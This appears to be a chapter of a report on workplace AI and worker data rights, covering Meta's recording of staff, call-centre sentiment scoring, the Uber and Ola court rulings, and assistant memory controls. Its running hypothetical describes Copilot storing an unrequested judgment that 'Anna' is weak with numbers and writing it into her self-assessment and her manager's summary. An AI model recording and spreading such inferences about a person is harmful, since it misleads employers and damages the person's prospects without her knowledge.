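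The general counsel's proposal would have come close to requiring disclosure nationwide, including in workplaces without a union. But the general counsel only brings cases, and the board never adopted the proposal. William Cowen, who became acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Employers still may not spy on union activity, and the older decisions on bargaining did not depend on the memo.

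### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents to carry out everyday computer tasks. The company said its models needed real examples of people doing such tasks, and that it would not use the data for anything else. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that the programme covered American staff and also took screenshots. It quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling an employee that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. In the same month Meta announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, so some employees could reasonably suspect that they were training their replacements.

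More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's employee tracking programme. After weeks of protest, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. Later that month, Meta paused the programme after it exposed sensitive employee data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

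Staff protests and Meta's own mistake had achieved what employees would have struggled to achieve under US law. They had little basis in federal privacy law to object to recording on the company's laptops. California's new rules require companies to assess the risks of training software only if the software will make significant decisions about people, identify them, or analyse their faces, emotions or bodies. An agent that learns to use drop-down menus does none of these things. The state's general rule on proportionate use does apply, and a regulator could ask why Meta needed recordings of real work when it could have paid volunteers to perform sample tasks.

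In Germany, Meta would have needed the works council's agreement. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer could not use evidence from a keystroke logger it had installed without a concrete suspicion against the employee.

Meta's programme recorded what people did, whereas Copilot's memory records conclusions about them. But if someone ran a language model over a month of Anna's recorded screens, it could count how often she reopened a formula and use that count to describe her as slow. Her main protection would then be Meta's promise not to use the data for another purpose, and colleagues had already seen data in the leak that they should never have seen.

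*Expertise capture in workplace AI* notes that stopping the recording in Meta's programme may not undo its effects. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether Meta had already trained a model on the recordings. If it had, the exemption one employee won in June would have come too late to protect her work from April and May.

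## Do workers manage to inspect and contest such records in practice?

Few researchers have studied whether employees can find and overturn what an office assistant has inferred about them. The closest evidence comes from jobs where employers have a longer history of using software to judge workers, such as those in British call centres.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and on interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the mood of a conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, while the software can analyse every one. A score based on all calls should depend less on luck than one based on a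 sample, and it can show where people need training.

Some workers saw their scores fall without explanation. Managers and software suppliers usually say that only the technical content of a call counts, but many of the union representatives suspected that the software also reacts to accents and puts neurodiverse colleagues at a disadvantage. Workers could not check this because they could not see the scoring criteria, and many managers did not understand the criteria well. According to the representatives, sentiment scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. The usual effect is probably smaller, since this figure is a maximum and comes from the union side.

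Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while others made this difficult. Workers seemed to resent the software less where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from interviews, and centres that offer reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways. It only describes how workers felt, so it doesn't show that the corrected scores were more accurate.

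The suspicion of bias is plausible. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 language models assess agents from 3,000 real call transcripts, then changed details that should not affect the verdict. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13% of verdicts flipped. The rate rose as high as 16.4% when the models also received information about the agent's past performance. Anna's entry, "needs help with quantitative work", is information of this kind, and a model that reads it before assessing her next forecast could judge the forecast more harshly.

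Most workers never get as far as challenging a score. In a 2024 survey of the Communication Workers Union's telecoms and finance members, 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked, according to CWU's *T&FS*. The union's summary omits the number of replies, but people who answer a union survey about technology are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

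Similar scoring is now used in legal work. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, describes software at Co-op Legal Services that uses OpenAI's technology to assess calls about wills and probate on more than 50 points. Managers receive pass-or-fail scores for dozens of staff. The company says the system supports coaching and that human judgment remains central, and an employer could say much the same about an assistant's memory.

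### What the Uber and Ola drivers obtained

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have gone further than most workers in using data protection law to see how software evaluates them. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought cases for them in Amsterdam. The chapter *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* calls these cases a prime example of workers using their data rights as a means of resistance.

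Ola kept an "earnings profile" and a "fraud probability score" on its drivers, which, like Anna's entry, were conclusions drawn by software. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam rejected the drivers' demand for all their personal data as too general, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers* (2021). But Ola had to give them access to the information behind the profile and the score. The drivers did better when they could name a record, which is difficult for employees who don't know what records exist.

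In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in the drivers' favour, recognising their right to information about the logic of the systems that match them with passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without hearing from them, and argued that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court saw no evidence that this review was much more than symbolic, and that Uber could not point to a case in which someone had decided after talking to the driver. The court also refused to let Uber withhold everything as a trade secret, and required it to release the data behind the closures so that the drivers could check whether the data were accurate.

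Some drivers had earlier received only a PDF with a general description of their data. In a parallel ruling the same day, the court ordered Uber to answer properly within a month or pay a penalty, according to WageIndicator.

Although the drivers had won on almost every point, Uber then disclosed very little. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* says that the company gave more detail about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic, but did not explain the profiling, the factors in the decision or the logic of the system. ADCU was on the drivers' side, but the court's finding supports its account. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. It set the penalty at €584,000 for the first 146 days, plus €4,000 for each further day. The judge wrote that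 Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

The data that drivers did obtain have been more useful when pooled. In 2026 a foundation began a collective action for drivers in seven countries (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, draws on trip records that the foundation obtained through access requests. From these records, the consultancy Oxera estimated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of Uber's automated decisions, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337.

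The claimant commissioned these estimates, which are provisional. Drivers who ask for their data may also be more likely than others to have lost money. But a single driver could hardly have shown any effect using only his own trips. Anna's colleagues could likewise request their entries together and compare them with who got which projects.

### Who has to answer for the software's conclusion

A manager with the authority to overrule a wrong conclusion may still have reasons not to. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five worked in finance, and five held management roles or worked under scheduling software.

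The doctors treated the software's suggestions as advice and made the final decision themselves. The bankers had to explain loan refusals they had not made and often did not understand. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the software gave them little opportunity to add this context. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for an outcome the software has largely decided.

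A recruiting director in the study could reject recommendations but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Anna's manager could easily be in the same position. If he reads in a summary that she is weak with numbers and puts her on the forecasting team anyway, he may have to justify that choice when a forecast goes wrong, whereas nobody is likely to ask why if he leaves her out.

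Workers whose shifts were set by software also wanted to question patterns across shifts. One crew member at a restaurant or café chain wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar, and whether the system rated that person as faster. An explanation of a single shift would not have answered this. The study was too small to show how common such problems are, and its participants used diagnostic, lending and scheduling tools, not assistants with a memory.

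### Whether people check what an assistant remembers

Employees can dispute an entry only if they think to look for it. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. One participant was unsure whether a memory function existed. Some thought their chats became part of the model's general training. Others believed that memory lasted only for one conversation, so they would have had no reason to open the memory settings.

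*Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues, who found that British chatbot users made little use of privacy controls and often misunderstood what deleting data does. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, only 25 of 80 ChatGPT users had ever told the assistant in a chat to remember or forget something. That count came from commands in conversations, so it would have missed anyone who deleted entries in the settings.

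Even people who want to control what an AI remembers about them find it awkward. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 American users who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with this experience, so the study doesn't show how common it is, but it shows why existing controls are often inadequate. Switching memory off also removes memories the user finds helpful, deleting single entries requires her to find them first, and a temporary chat works only if she chooses it before the conversation starts.

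Xu and colleagues built a filter called FENCE to deal with this. The user selects kinds of information, such as health or finances, and FENCE keeps conversations containing them out of memory unless she makes an exception. Fifteen people tried it and described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. It would suit someone who mentions an illness, but it might not help Anna, whose requests contained only spreadsheets and who never told the assistant that she had a weakness. To catch the entry about her, a filter would have to check the conclusion the assistant was about to store.

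Deletion can also leave traces. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built a memory for Google's Gemma 3 models that let users delete individual exchanges. The model revealed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was told to forget them. But a targeted test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, and a deleted exchange may already have influenced other stored material. Copilot instead stores written notes and merges related ones, so part of a deleted remark could survive in another note.

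### Anna's entry, from the settings page to the court

Suppose Anna's employer has a works council and has left Copilot's memory on. On 3 March she asks Copilot to draft her self-assessment for the annual appraisal. Copilot draws on the entry about her numeracy and adds a sentence saying she would welcome support with figures. Anna is in a hurry and sends the document without noticing the sentence. Two days later her manager has Copilot summarise his team's self-assessments, and the summary lists numbers as her weak point. On 10 March he offers her a spreadsheet course. He will choose the forecasting team on 31 March.

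A rule forbidding managers to read Anna's memory would not have helped, because nobody opened it. He got the conclusion from a document with her name on it.

If she knows that Copilot stores things she never told it, she can look for the entry the same evening, in the settings and by asking Copilot, though neither is certain to show it. If it appears, she should copy it and the spreadsheet chats before deleting anything, because deleting those chats should remove the inference within a week but would also remove her own evidence that she had only asked for second checks. None of this changes the self-assessment or the manager's summary.

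For those, Anna's fastest remedy is to talk to her manager. She no longer has a reason to keep the entry from him, since he has already read the remark. He could correct the summary in a few minutes, as managers in some of the call centres can correct a score. But he would have to believe that software wrote the sentence, which Anna may not be able to prove. He would also have to be willing to depart from the summary, which the recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study found hard to justify.

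If Anna sends an access request on 12 March, her employer normally has until 12 April to answer, almost two weeks after her manager picks the team. A complex request can take until June. She can go through the data protection officer to keep her name confidential, and should ask specifically for the memory entry, its earlier versions, the summary and the manager's prompts about her. Copilot stores memories as contact cards in a hidden folder in her mailbox, so an administrator who looks only at chats could report in good faith that there is no memory entry.

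If the company deletes Copilot chats after 30 days, the manager's exchange of 5 March could disappear in early April, before the answer is due, so Anna should immediately ask the employer to preserve it for a possible legal claim. Even a complete answer may give her only two similar sentences, because the audit log doesn't record what Copilot did with its memory. If the entry is older than the self-assessment, that would support her account but not prove it.

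A correction claim can take another month. Anna could enclose forecasts that she built alone, and the employer could reply that the entry is an opinion and that she submitted the self-assessment herself. The personnel department would probably delete the entry and accept a new self-assessment, since both are easy, but her manager might still remember the old one. She can demand that the employer stop using the disputed data while it checks them, but somebody then has to tell the manager before 31 March, which would end her anonymity.

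The works council can act sooner if Anna goes to it at the start. Within days, a member could ask the personnel department to postpone the choice of team, though the employer could refuse. The council must take up a complaint it considers justified, but the conciliation committee cannot decide her individual legal claims, such as a right to deletion. The council could also find out whether Copilot had put similar sentences into other people's self-assessments, which Anna cannot see. It would need to know that memory affects the documents Copilot drafts, and might need an expert to test this.

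Rules negotiated afterwards would probably come too late for this project. The council would also have to write them with this case in mind, because a ban on using memories in staff decisions might not cover a sentence from a self-assessment. The agreement would have to stop the assistant from storing judgments of ability or adding them to drafts.

Anna can complain to the data protection authority of her federal state without a lawyer or a fee. The authority can demand documents and order the employer to correct or delete data. It must update her on progress within three months but has no fixed deadline for a decision. The Uber fine mentioned earlier began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The drivers complained to the French regulator, and the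 Dutch regulator took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It issued the fine in August 2026, and Uber has appealed.

Uber also denies that its software ever permanently closed an account on its own, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber €825m over automated suspensions*. A single complaint about five words would be simpler to investigate, but an overworked authority could easily put it off. Many people would not think to complain. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could demand human involvement in an automated decision.

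Finally, Anna could sue in the labour court for access, deletion or the removal of a false appraisal from her file. In the first instance each side pays its own lawyer, even if it wins, although a union may cover this for its members. The Ola drivers waited two years between the first judgment and the appeal, and half a year after the appeal rulings Uber had still not given two drivers the required explanation. Anna's project might be over before her case was decided. She would also have to show that the sentence kept her off the team, and her manager could name other reasons. Compensation could be small, as the €200 in the Workday case suggests. A lawsuit makes more sense if the remark remains in an appraisal that affects her bonus or promotion.

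### The same entry without a works council

If Anna's company has no works council, she still has her individual rights but lacks representatives who could ask questions for several employees without naming them. She and her colleagues could still send their access requests together, as the drivers did, but each would have to do so under their own name.

A small company may not have a data protection officer either, since German law generally requires one only where at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. Anna might then have to write to the owner. If the company has no more than ten employees, the general law against unfair dismissal usually doesn't protect her. The employer is not allowed to punish her for using her rights, but if she were dismissed, she would have to prove that this was the reason.

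A small employer can also act faster. If the owner agrees the sentence is wrong, he can correct the summary and switch off Copilot's personalisation for everyone the same afternoon, without negotiating with anybody.

### The same entry in a private account

Now suppose the company does have a works council, but Anna uses ChatGPT with her own login for her spreadsheets and the self-assessment. She has much more control over the entry because her employer cannot search the account. She can delete saved memories and ask OpenAI for a copy of her data, as the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* did. If OpenAI refused, she could complain to her state authority, but the Irish regulator would probably lead the case because OpenAI has its European base in Ireland.

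The works council would probably have no say over the account, given the Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT. Once the sentence is in the self-assessment, it is in the employer's files, and she has to contest it there as before. To explain where it came from, she may have to admit that she broke the rules by putting company figures into a private account. She could decide to accept the spreadsheet course instead.

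A private account can also bring details from home into work. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 54% of participants had at least one stored entry containing especially sensitive data, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store such information unless the user asks. If Anna had asked ChatGPT about an illness, the draft of her self-assessment could mention that too.
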